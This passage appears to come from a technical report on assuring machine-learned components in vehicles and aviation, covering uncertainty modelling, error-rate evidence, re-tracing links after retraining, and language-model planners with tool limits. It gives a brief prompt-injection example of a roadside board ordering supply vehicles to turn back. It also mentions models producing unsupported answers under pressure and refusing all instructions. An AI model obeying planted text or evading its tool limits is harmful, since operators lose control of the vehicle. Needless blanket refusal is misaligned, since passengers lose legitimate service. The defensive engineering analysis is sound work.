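| Effect | What the uncertainty leads to elsewhere in the system |
| Uncertainty topic | A group of related uncertainties |
| Measurement | A number, such as an accuracy or a measurement error |

In a model of adaptive cruise control, for example, the radar is an indeterminacy source. The controller makes a decision when the radar is clear and sends a signal, but keeps waiting if the radar is blocked. The modellers attach a high collision risk to a blocked radar. They label the uncertainty as epistemic and partly reducible, because a second sensor would help but could be blocked too.

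The two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes hard to tell apart. The standard treats aleatory uncertainty (its word for aleatoric) as impossible to reduce with more knowledge, whereas the National Academies expect better sensors to reduce some of it. A team that labels fog as one or the other should record which definition it uses.

The researchers tried the extension on seven existing models totaling 3,685 lines. They marked 115 uncertain elements and 91 sources of uncertainty. Of those sources, 87 were non-determinism, usually a part or connection that might or might not be working. Nearly half of the uncertain elements came from a model of a mining spaceship in an online game.

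The results show that the vocabulary can describe many kinds of system, but they offer little guidance on error rates. None of the seven case studies is described as containing a learned component. Only one of the 115 uncertain elements is a quantity, a car's wheel diameter with an error of 1.5%. The modellers replaced the fixed value of 33 inches with a range from 32.505 to 33.495, which works because wheels do not vary much beyond that. A pedestrian detector's 1% miss rate cannot become a range in the same way, because the detector either finds or misses each pedestrian.

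The researchers also chose the labels by hand, and tools to check them for consistency are still in development. For now, the extension seems best suited to recording gaps in a team's knowledge and which parts of the system those gaps affect.

### A confidence value for a self-parking car

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) go further and calculate a confidence value while the vehicle is moving. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. A neural network detects obstacles, and an emergency brake acts when one is too close. The main requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian.

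Their method connects the hazard to that value in five steps:

1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do and which conditions affect each ability. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather and the light.
2. They analyse the hazard and draw a *fault tree*, which shows the combinations of events that could lead to a collision.
3. They attach measurable conditions to each event. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres.
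4. They turn the fault tree into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. They add the quality of the training data, the network's own uncertainty and the quality of the tests.
5. During the drive, the car enters the current conditions, such as rain, and the Bayesian network recalculates the confidence in each part of the safety argument.

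The confidence values attach to particular pieces of evidence in the assurance case, at the same kind of assurance claim point that ISO/PAS 8800 uses. A reviewer could therefore see which evidence weakens when it starts to rain. A Bayesian network can also represent shared causes of errors. If rain makes late detection and weak braking more likely, one "rain" node can affect both, so the calculation need not treat them as independent.

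The numbers in it are less trustworthy than its structure. Experts fill in most of the initial probability tables, although developers can update them from simulations. The measure of data completeness divides the number of relevant samples by the total, so it doesn't account for how varied those samples are. A dataset in which half the images show pedestrians would score 0.5 whether those images came from 500 streets or from one.

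Some of the operating limits the researchers learned from simulation also conflict with each other. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain with 3 km of visibility can satisfy one rule that puts it inside the operational domain and another that puts it outside.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the software displayed a confidence value. They report no error rates and do not compare the confidence values with how often the detector was right. The demonstration shows that the calculation can run during a drive, but not that the detector is right 90% of the time when the displayed value is 0.9. This would be fairly simple to test in a simulator, because it provides the position of every pedestrian.

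### Whether measured rates are enough at moderate levels

Butler and Finelli call a failure rate between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate". Below 10⁻⁷, hardly anyone expects testing alone to be enough. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but says this limit isn't low enough for critical avionics. People disagree about the moderate range. That range matters now because the first issue of ED-324 will stop at assurance level C, and civil aviation usually allows the corresponding "major" failures at a rate of up to about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

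Supporters of measured rates can argue that a fleet can log 300,000 hours. They can also measure each scenario separately, so that good results in common scenarios do not hide failures in rare ones. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog. If 1% of its pedestrians appear in fog, it misses about 0.15% overall. An operator who moves the car to a city where 10% of pedestrians appear in fog can calculate in advance that the overall rate will rise to about 0.6%.

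Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives this side some support in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. Ashmore argues that reliability figures help show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case. Where they can, a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But Ashmore doubts that quantifying reliability is practical for every system.

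Measuring each scenario separately takes a lot of data. The stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations of conditions, so supporting an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate in each would take more than 5 million signs, all correctly detected. Even if the team spread its 52,000 images evenly and kept them all for testing, each combination would get about 30, and 30 perfect results support a limit of only about 10%. Teams therefore have to merge scenarios, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid.

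The other side holds that no error rate can replace *design evidence*, which is evidence about how a component works and how its developers built it. The network that told bears from dogs by the snow could classify 3,000 bears in snow without an error, which would put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.1%, and still fail on the first bear on grass. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit without revealing the fault. A developer could find the fault with a handful of images by examining which parts of them the network used.

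This seems the best argument against relying on error rates alone, and it applies to an error rate of 10⁻³ as much as to one of 10⁻⁹. Supporters of that approach can correctly reply that the test was unrepresentative, but making it representative requires knowledge of the design and the data.

Design evidence also has limits. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very unlikely accidents are often wrong. Design evidence is weaker still for neural networks because their weights are unreadable.

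It is sensible to combine measured failure rates with evidence from the design, but how much each can contribute depends on the target. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a team wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but tests it for only a thousand. The team essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. For a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a fleet can accumulate enough hours for measurements to provide much of the evidence, with design evidence showing that the tests were fair. For a target of 10⁻⁹, nearly all the confidence has to come from the design.

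### Data that would settle the dispute

Developers could test the case for measured error rates by publishing a forecast for each scenario before deployment, such as "at most 0.1% of pedestrians missed in rain", and then comparing it with the rate in service. They would need an independent way to find misses, such as having people review a random sample of recordings, because a detector does not log the objects it misses. Developers could also use these recordings to check whether the detector's confidence values were calibrated in each scenario and how often the detector and its monitor missed the same object.

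The study should include components with similar test results but different amounts of design evidence. If the forecasts of their failure rates turned out equally accurate, the extra design evidence would have added little. If the components with less design evidence failed more often than forecast, a measured error rate would not be enough even at moderate levels.

Large fleets already drive enough to make this possible. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles come to about 13 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, the upper limit on its rate would be roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided the cars and roads had stayed the same throughout. No fleet could establish a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way in a reasonable time. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments in that range can show that a reliability model is wrong but never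 that it is right.

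## Whether the system model stays true after retraining

The limit calculated from Waymo's 270 million miles holds only if the cars stayed the same throughout, and developers rarely go that long without changing a learned component. In the SysML v2 model of the planner, retraining might change a single line, from *offroad-v3* to *offroad-v4*. The ports, the clearance requirement and the links to test results would look the same, even though the tests ran on a network no longer in the vehicle.

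The National Academies call the cycle of finding new objects, collecting data and retraining the "outer loop". If the new object is a kind of vehicle, the developers also need separate verification images and a change to the path planning so that the car behaves sensibly around it.

### One retraining, step by step

Suppose three-wheeled delivery vehicles appear in a city where a driverless car operates. The developers add "delivery vehicle" to the labels that the detector can report and retrain it, which turns version 7 into version 8. They test both versions on the same 10,000 vehicles and count an error whenever the detector misses a vehicle or gives it the wrong label:

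| Scenario | Vehicles tested | Errors, version 7 | Errors, version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 500 | 200 (40%) | 20 (4%) |
| Motorcycles at night | 500 | 10 (2%) | 25 (5%) |
| All others | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 81 (0.9%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 126 (1.3%) |

Version 8 performs much better overall, but its error rate for motorcycles at night is 5%, above the required limit of 3%. The delivery vehicles have a single headlamp, and in the dark the network now mistakes some motorcycles for delivery vehicles. The planner predicts that a delivery vehicle will travel at 25 km/h, so the automated vehicle may pull out in front of a motorcycle travelling at 60 km/h.

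With only 50 motorcycles in the test, the same rates would have meant one error before retraining and two or three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore needs enough test cases in each scenario to detect when performance in that scenario has got worse.

Requirements tools commonly mark a link as *suspect* when the element at one end changes, and keep the mark until someone has checked the link. For version 8, the marks should spread like this:

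| Item with its own version | What changed | Links that become suspect | Check or re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New images and a new label | To the data requirements | Check the labels, the coverage and any overlap with test images |
| Constituent ODD | A new vehicle type and a new mix of types | To the operational domain and the monitor for unfamiliar images | Compare the data with the new distribution, then update and test the monitor |
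| Weights | Potentially all of them | To every test result for version 7 | Repeat the tests in every scenario, on the training machines and on the car's computer |
| Calibration | The meaning of the confidence values | To the planner's rule for slowing down | Measure calibration in each scenario |
| Contract | A new label at the output port, and new error rates | To the planner's assumptions and the proof about the whole car | Rerun the proof and test the planner with delivery vehicles |
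| Test results | A failure at night | To the claims that the old results supported | Measure how often the detector and its monitor now miss the same object |
| Assurance case | Counter-evidence against the claim about motorcycles | To every claim above it | Review the argument once the new results are in |

The brakes' contract and the stopping-distance formula do not depend on the detector, so they stay valid and the team does not need to check them again.

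The row for the weights involves the most work. If a programmer changes the incubator's alarm, the proof about its heater still holds, because the two are separate pieces of code. But retraining the detector on images of delivery vehicles changed how it handles motorcycles, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the weights. Better traceability links can't fix this. Existing methods for tracing a change through an assurance case also have trouble with false alarms. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes two such methods. One follows traceability links but works only with a particular template for machine-learned components, and the other requires people to weed out the false alarms by hand.

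Detecting that a result is out of date is much easier, and SysML v2 can already do it:

```
item def TestEvidence {
    attribute testedWeights : String;
    attribute deployedWeights : String;
    assert constraint { testedWeights == deployedWeights }
}
```

Each attribute holds a hash, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if any weight changes. When version 8 goes into the car, the constraint fails for every old test result until the team repeats that test.

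The developers might fix the fault by collecting more images of motorcycles at night and giving errors on them more weight in training. That produces version 9, and the results for version 8 may not hold for it either. If the team keeps retraining until one version passes, it also needs new test images for the final check, because that version may have passed on the old ones by chance.

### Missing links in a model of Apollo 11

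A tool can mark a link as suspect only if someone recorded the link. Gower, Henshaw and Ji (2026), in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE*, examined a public SysML v2 reconstruction of Apollo 11, which they consider exemplary by current standards. The model requires five F-1 engines on the rocket's first stage and a thrust of at least 34.5 meganewtons (MN) at liftoff. It lists each engine at 6,770 kilonewtons:

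*5 × 6,770 kN = 33.85 MN*

The total is 0.65 MN short of the requirement, but the model doesn't calculate the total or flag the conflict. Its only explanation for having five engines is a sentence about the thrust needed to lift a massive rocket. It doesn't link to the 1969 flight report that the engine figure comes from, or to the 1961 committee papers that compare four engines with five.

For many values, an engineer cannot find out who produced the value, how they derived it or where the evidence is. The engineer also cannot tell whether the value is a design target, a guess or a verified result. SysML v2 can record whether a requirement passed its test, but it has no built-in way to mark which of these a single value is.

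Gower and colleagues also put fifteen questions about derivations to three commercial language models that worked from the Apollo model. When the language models were given a pretend deadline, nine of the fifteen answers contained historically plausible material that the Apollo model did not support. Adding a hand-written layer of sources and statuses halved the failures under pressure. An engineer who asks an AI assistant about version 8 could presumably get an equally plausible answer based on version 7.

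This is one model, and Gower and colleagues do not claim to know how common such gaps are. The model's makers were reconstructing a historic rocket, not certifying a new one, so models from real certification projects may have better links.

The Saturn V's thrust will never change, though, so a missing link in its model does little harm. A detector that its developers retrain every month gets new error rates each time. If nobody linked the 3% limit on its error rate for motorcycles to the planner's rule for pulling out, no tool will mark the rule as suspect when that rate reaches 5%, and the model will still look consistent.

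Complete links aren't enough either, because Gower and colleagues' criteria describe a value only at the moment someone looks it up. They name compulsory suspect marks as the first extension their framework needs. They also note that traceability schemes have tended to fail because recording links takes work, and the people who do it seldom benefit. That work has to be repeated after each retraining, which is a good reason to have the training software write the records itself.

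### Freezing the model

The most cautious policy is to freeze the network and treat every retrained version as a new design. Aviation's draft standard comes close to this policy by excluding models that adapt in service. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for caution: without a guarantee made in advance, an updated model must be completely re-evaluated before it can be used in a safety-critical system. The paper adds that full re-evaluation is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data the team can no longer get.

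Freezing a network keeps the system model's description of it true, but the description of its surroundings can still go out of date. In the example, delivery vehicles make up 5% of the traffic and version 7 has an overall error rate of 3%. If their share grows to 20%, the frozen network's error rate rises to nearly 9%, even though its weights stay the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other changes that can undermine a claim about a deployed system, including a replaced or recalibrated sensor, a firmware update, and new users or tasks. A frozen network therefore needs suspect links too, and freezing works best where the surroundings change slowly.

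### Changes within an agreed envelope

A regulator or customer can also agree in advance which changes need only limited tests. The US Department of Defense wants to move in this direction, according to *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), which summarises a November 2025 memorandum on buying weapons faster. The department wants accredited test pipelines for continuous updates to systems in the field. It also wants to validate module interfaces, so that programmes can substitute components "without full system requalification (where safety permits)". Programme leaders could then modify systems "within established parameters without complete recertification".

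*Engineering the Software-Defined Enterprise* (2026), a set of conference slides, attributes the wording on substitution to the acquisition strategy released with the memorandum, and quotes it as a call for "a roadmap and policy recommendations". The wording therefore states an aim, and the rules are still to come. In the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* itself, the Department of War expects model-based engineering to reduce the re-testing needed to certify a system.

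A validated interface may be most of what a programme needs for a radio or a battery, but it is not enough for a learned component, as the two planners that fit the same block showed. Checking version 8's ports would reveal the new label but not the trouble with motorcycles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update that keeps its interface contract may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary may invalidate several claims elsewhere. That is reasonable if the contract specifies data formats and also limits errors in each scenario. There are no rules yet for deciding which claims remain valid after an update.

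The department also plans to score programmes on how quickly they deliver and on how many outside modules they integrate without the original developer's help. Integrators who replace a network without that help may lack the training data they need to work out what changed, unless the contract for the network includes it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the envelope. They look for a region *T* around the current weights in which every possible setting keeps the average error on the old task below a limit *δ*:

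*for every θ′ in T: average error of the network with weights θ′ ≤ δ*

Suppose a network had one weight, now 0.80, and the certified region ran from 0.75 to 0.88. If retraining produced 0.95, the method would move the weight back to 0.88. The guarantee holds regardless of the data or training method. With several old tasks, the new weights must lie where all the certified regions overlap. A team could presumably treat each scenario as a task, with 3% as the limit for motorcycles at night, and rule out version 8 before testing it.

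The guarantee covers only the old tasks. The region may be too small for the network to learn about delivery vehicles, and at the extreme it contains only the current weights, which amounts to a freeze. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the team estimates the average error from a sample. The experiments used handwritten digits, small photographs and text tasks such as detecting hate speech, so it is not yet known whether the method works for a vehicle's detector. Until it does, an envelope has to rely on tests in every scenario. An envelope still seems the most practical policy for components that need regular updates, because it would have stopped version 8 without forcing the team to re-examine the brakes.

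### Updating the argument from field data

Others want the assurance case to change continuously as evidence arrives from the road. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach numbers to each claim and update them during operation. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which they convert as follows:

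*belief = found ÷ (found + missed + 2) = 95.6%*

*disbelief = missed ÷ (found + missed + 2) = 4.3%*

*uncertainty = 2 ÷ (found + missed + 2) = 0.1%*

During a drive, a monitor counts the frames in which the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Belief in the claim grows gradually while there are no violations, and a violation immediately shifts some of it to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann chose this fast response over the standard statistical update because they wanted the argument to reflect danger promptly.

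Belief needs to adjust quickly after retraining, when old evidence can outweigh new. Suppose a retrained detector misses 20 of its first 100 cones. If the team adds these results to the old counts, belief falls only from 95.6% to 95.0%. Calculated from the new version's own record, it is 78%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sensibly proposes dating every piece of evidence, tracing it to a version, and arguing explicitly that the new version is as safe as the previous one.

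Herd and Heinemann tested their method in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone, but a car on a real road doesn't have this information. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that the car's current scenario may also be uncertain, such as whether it is raining, and that most monitors report only whether a limit was broken, not how likely a failure is.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) insists that the safety argument for a vehicle must never be invalid after deployment, but field data about a retrained version can arrive only once that version is on the road. The first evidence that it handles motorcycles badly at night might be a crash. Field data can correct the argument only after release, so each new version needs its own tests beforehand. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, finds little direct evidence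 so far that automatic re-certification works.

Langford's *MoDALAS* takes a more modest approach, using a model during operation to decide when to trust a learned component. The model is a tree of goals for a small rover on a construction site, and each goal has a formula that the rover can evaluate from its sensors. A second neural network looks at the same camera images as the object detector and predicts how much the conditions will reduce the share of objects the detector finds. If the predicted loss is under 5%, the rover carries on. Between 5% and 10%, it slows down and keeps further away from objects, and above 10% it stops. In the demonstration, a dust cloud from a truck made the rover slow down, and glare from a windscreen made it stop.

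Each evaluation result also serves as evidence in the rover's assurance case, so the argument reflects current conditions. The goals stay fixed while the rover operates. The second network learned the weaknesses of one detector, so its predictions may be wrong if the developers retrain that detector. The link between the two networks then becomes suspect, and the team has to test the second network again and probably retrain it.

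## What changes when the component is a general-purpose model

The rover's two networks each do one task, and their developers chose the images used to train them. Engineers now also want to install large models that another company has pre-trained for general use. A *language model* takes in text and produces text. A *vision-language model* also takes in images, and a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns images and instructions into movement. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and its first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026).

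The breadth of general-purpose models is useful. An operator can tell a vehicle what to do in ordinary words, and a vision-language model might recognise a three-wheeled delivery vehicle missing from the detector's labels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* says such models can infer how objects interact and what people intend, which reduces the work of building a perception system by hand. But the same breadth undermines assumptions behind all five ways of representing a learned component.

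### Five assumptions under strain

Every approach so far starts from a statement of what the component is for. Automotive engineers, for example, list a vehicle's functions and ask how each could fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that nobody builds a large model to a full behavioural specification, and that developers discover its capabilities after training. A language model installed to interpret commands can also write programs and translate Polish. Nobody can remove the translation ability from its weights the way a programmer would delete code that no requirement calls for.

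The data-centred approach needs training data that a reviewer can inspect. Suppliers train large models on huge, largely uncurated collections of text, which the buyer usually cannot see. Even with access, a reviewer would struggle to say whether the text covers "commands to a supply vehicle", because nobody collected it for that purpose. The buyer also cannot check that the test commands were absent from the training data. The team can still inspect the examples it used to adapt the model and the tests it wrote.

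Declared limits and contracts both depend on bounded outputs. A tool can measure the clearance of a planned path, but a port that carries text allows almost any output. A model that chooses from 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁹⁴ different answers that are 20 fragments long. Some models also have several kinds of output, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a refusal in words achieves nothing if the model can still start the forbidden action through code or a tool.

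Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Developers can fix the weights of a copy stored on the vehicle, but a model reached over a network may change without notice, and a team that rents a model has no weights file to hash. Fixing the weights also guarantees less than it does for a pedestrian detector, because the developers' standing instructions, called the *prompt*, can change the model's behaviour as much as retraining could. Even identical inputs may produce different outputs, because language models often pick each word fragment at random from several likely ones, though developers can usually turn this off.

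The last assumption is that the input distribution is known, which both the constituent ODD and any measured error rate require. People can phrase a command in endless ways, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the quality of one model's work depended on how a task was framed. Outsiders can also plant text that the model treats as an instruction (*prompt injection*). For example, a vision-language model might obey a roadside board that reads "All supply vehicles turn back". No distribution describes such inputs, because an attacker picks them for their effect.

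General skill is also a poor guide to performance in one field. *Pre-Flight* (2026) tests language models with 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations and aviation rules. The best score was 82.7%, up from roughly 75% in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz. The benchmark is meant for business uses that are not safety-critical, and its questions have a fixed format, unlike an operator's speech over a noisy radio.

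### What the system model has to record

For the planner in the earlier SysML example, the type of model and the name of the dataset fitted on one line. A general-purpose model needs a longer entry, because much of what determines its behaviour lies outside the weights:

| Item | How it can change behaviour | What engineers should record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One new sentence may alter many answers | The full text, its version and who approved it |
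| Tools | They let the model search, send messages or move the vehicle | Each tool's version, permitted arguments and contract |
| Retrieved content | A manual, map or message enters the model's input during operation | The permitted sources, their dates and whether outsiders can write to them |
| Permissions | They determine which tools work in which situation | The rule for each tool and who may relax it |
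| Supplier updates | A new version can behave differently everywhere | The exact version, who controls updates, and the tests to repeat |
| Settings | Random choice and length limits affect each answer | The values used in testing and in service |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds any code the model generates and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. It also recommends keeping trusted rules apart from untrusted content. A system model could give each its own input port, so that a reviewer can see whether text from a roadside board can reach the port reserved for the developers' rules.

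The output port needs a stricter type than text. The same survey recommends that a model submit a structured proposal stating its target, preconditions, expected effects, time limit and what to do if the action fails. Ordinary software can then reject a proposal whose preconditions are false, without interpreting the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for more detail in the perception interface, including units, coordinate systems, how long an observation stays valid, and an explicit "unknown" value. It treats this interface description as a versioned contract, which engineers revise along with the model, its data and its operational domain.

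A hash of the weights is therefore no longer enough to show that a test result is current. The constraint from the retraining example would have to compare the whole configuration, including the prompt and the tools. Live content is harder to check this way because a message that arrives during a mission has no tested version to compare it with. Engineers can fix the source and format of such messages in advance, but not their content.

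### Two uses on one vehicle

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries supplies around a military base, and an operator gives it orders by radio. In one design, a language model matches each order to one of twenty fixed tasks. For "Go back to the gate and wait there", it should choose *returnToGate*. Conventional software then carries out the task.

In SysML v2, the output could look like this:

```
enum def Task {
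    hold;
    returnToGate;
    reverseTenMetres;
    // 17 more tasks
    askAgain;
}

port def TaskOut { out attribute task : Task; }
```

A few lines of ordinary code compare the model's answer with the list. If the answer matches no task, or does not arrive within two seconds, the code outputs *askAgain* and the operator has to repeat the order. Engineers can therefore prove that the port always delivers a listed value, whatever the network does.

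A team has to measure whether the model picks the *right* task. With 20 tasks, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to mistake one for another, and the team can rank them by potential harm. If 3,000 independent, realistic orders produce no dangerous mistake, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The contract's assumptions might be that the order is in English, comes from an authorised operator and reaches the model without transcription errors.

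A stronger argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. Engineers can assume that the model picks the worst possible task at every moment, and check whether the conventional software still keeps the vehicle safe. *reverseTenMetres* passes this test if the software refuses to reverse unless the rear lidar shows a clear path. *hold* is dangerous on a railway crossing, so the software must drive clear of the rails before stopping. If all twenty tasks pass, a wrong choice can ruin the mission but cannot by itself cause a collision, provided the lidar and other sensors are reliable.

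In the other design, the operator says "Get the medical supplies to the depot before dark, and avoid the flooded road", and the model works out how. The model has eight tools, which search the map, check the weather, plan a route, aim the camera, send radio messages, drive to a point, open the cargo door and run a program. A plan of ten tool calls can take just over a billion forms (8¹⁰), not counting the different destinations and messages the model could supply.

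Engineers can still give each tool a contract. The driving tool can reject destinations outside the base, and the cargo door can stay shut while the vehicle is moving. But a series of permitted calls may do harm together. For example, the vehicle could park across the ambulance exit, or report to another vehicle that a road is clear after checking the wrong road. A contract that rules out all such plans would need the condition "if the plan is sensible", and nobody knows how to write that condition, just as nobody knows how to write "if the image contains a pedestrian".

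| | Choosing among twenty tasks | Planning freely with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary code can guarantee | The output is always on the list | Each call stays within its tool's limits |
| What testers can measure | The rate of each kind of mistake | The share of sample missions that go well |
| What hostile text can cause | A wrong task from the list | Any harm that permitted calls can do in combination |
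| What to repeat after an update | A fixed set of orders | Whole missions, and a search for new capabilities |
| What can have a useful contract | The component | The tools and permissions, but not the quality of the plan |

#### Limiting a free planner

A planner can choose its plans freely and still work inside an agreed boundary. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks at three points, because some facts become available only as a plan proceeds. In its example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

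Before the robot uses its sensors, a *user layer* checks the plan against the instruction and the rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or sends the robot into a room during a rest period. An *operational layer* then checks the surroundings, blocking the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowering the speed limit in a dim corridor. While the robot moves, a *functional layer* monitors its motion and intervenes if necessary.

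The operational layer also sets an *autonomy envelope*, which consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted tools and a maximum number of steps before the next checkpoint. For the supply vehicle, a checkpoint after every three calls would cut the possible sequences from a billion to 512. Also forbidding the cargo door and program runner tools at night would leave 216. The envelope suits a system model because conventional software can enforce its few values. The checkpoints help only if the person or program doing the checking can recognise a bad plan.

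Each layer has a contract that it meets with a certain probability, and the guarantee of one layer serves as the assumption of the next. If *p_U*, *p_O* and *p_F* are the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, then

*probability that all three hold ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2*

This limit holds even if the failures are not independent. If each probability is 99.9%, at least 99.7% of plans satisfy all three layers. But a vehicle that makes ten plans an hour could still produce 0.03 bad plans an hour, 3,000 times the 10⁻⁵ an hour that civil aviation allows for major failures. The comparison is harsh because many bad plans would break a rule without hurting anyone, but it shows how demanding each layer's target would have to be.

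Bensalem and colleagues argue for their architecture but report no trial of the whole. They acknowledge that there is no settled way to estimate the probabilities from an agent's records, in which one step affects the next. Some of the parts do have results. Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline customer-service tests. Such rules could require the supply vehicle to check the flood map before driving. In a benchmark that Bensalem and colleagues cite, sixteen agents scored 68.4% for avoiding unsafe content but only 30.4% for avoiding unsafe behaviour. Newer models may do better, but the gap is a reason to limit the tools as well as the text.

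### Safety cases for cars that take instructions

Cars driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model are harder to contain than either design for the supply vehicle, because the same model reads the instruction and drives the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* advises against giving a general-purpose model direct control, which a VLA has by design. It also recommends that a monitor hand over to a verified controller when something goes wrong.

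*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to argue about the safety of cars driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models. Its example is SimLingo, a research system that drives with a camera, follows instructions and comments on what it is doing. The new hazard is an instruction that the car should not follow, such as "reverse" when someone is standing behind it.

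Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, starts from the usual automotive hazard analysis. They list five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine scenarios, such as intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each scenario, they consider what happens if a function fails, and rate the risk.

Ordinary hazard analysis deals only with things that go wrong. Yu and colleagues add *safe events*, which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. These are necessary because a car could avoid following dangerous instructions by refusing every instruction, but it would then be useless.

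They then build the argument in Goal Structuring Notation from two reusable patterns. The *Reject Instruction* pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and splits it into a smaller claim for each scenario. The *Accept Adequate Instructions* pattern does the same for the claim that the car carries out safe ones. Both contain blanks that an engineer fills in for a particular car. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in a simulator, with a single camera and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

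The two patterns are useful because a team that uses them has to state both kinds of error. Suppose passengers give 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the car rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. It would reject 9 dangerous instructions and about 20 safe ones, so most refusals would be mistakes and passengers might learn to insist.

However, the patterns rely on somebody being able to tell which instructions are dangerous. Yu and colleagues recognise that this depends on the situation. "Turn left" needs one label at an empty junction and another in front of a lorry. A team could label all 180 combinations of the supply vehicle's twenty tasks and nine scenarios in a few days. Free-form spoken instructions can't all be listed this way, and the nine scenarios give little information about details such as the lorry's position.

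Yu and colleagues show how to organise an argument, but they do not test whether SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions often enough. The last step of their procedure is to search the system's documents for evidence supporting each remaining claim. Unless someone also looks for evidence against the claims, this step carries the risk that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case. The work covers one system in one simulator and leaves ambiguous and hostile instructions for later. Those omissions are serious for a car that takes instructions from its passengers, since "pull over here" is ambiguous on almost any road.

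### Claims that need no full specification

An assurance case can also make narrower claims than "the component meets its specification". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, which can overlap. For the supply vehicle, an assertion might be that the model chooses the right task for 98% of orders, and a constraint might be that no output can make the vehicle exceed 5 metres per second. A capability claim might be that the model cannot get around the limits on its tools, even when testers try to make it.

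The claim that the speed limit holds can rest on a proof about the motor controller, so it remains valid when the supplier replaces the language model. The claim that the model cannot get around its limits depends on how hard the testers tried, and a new version or a cleverer prompt may overturn it. It is therefore better to base as much of the safety argument as possible on constraints like the speed limit.

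When nobody can define the right answer, a team can argue by comparison instead. It might claim that the planner's routes are no more dangerous than a human dispatcher's, which resembles the UK defence ministry's rule about replacing a person. But the dispatcher may never have been certified, and a comparison of averages could hide a few mistakes that no dispatcher would make.

### What the guidance covers

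European aviation rules do not yet cover generative AI, models that produce text, images or code. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes NPA 2025-07 as covering supervised and unsupervised learning, with hybrid and generative systems to follow. The first issue of ED-324 will probably exclude most language models too, because it covers only supervised learning and developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning as well.

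EASA's Proposed Issue 03, the draft guidance from June 2026, goes further and explicitly covers large language models, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. EASA's announcement, which invited comments until 12 August, does not mention language models. According to the post, the draft allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance. The post does not give the limits.

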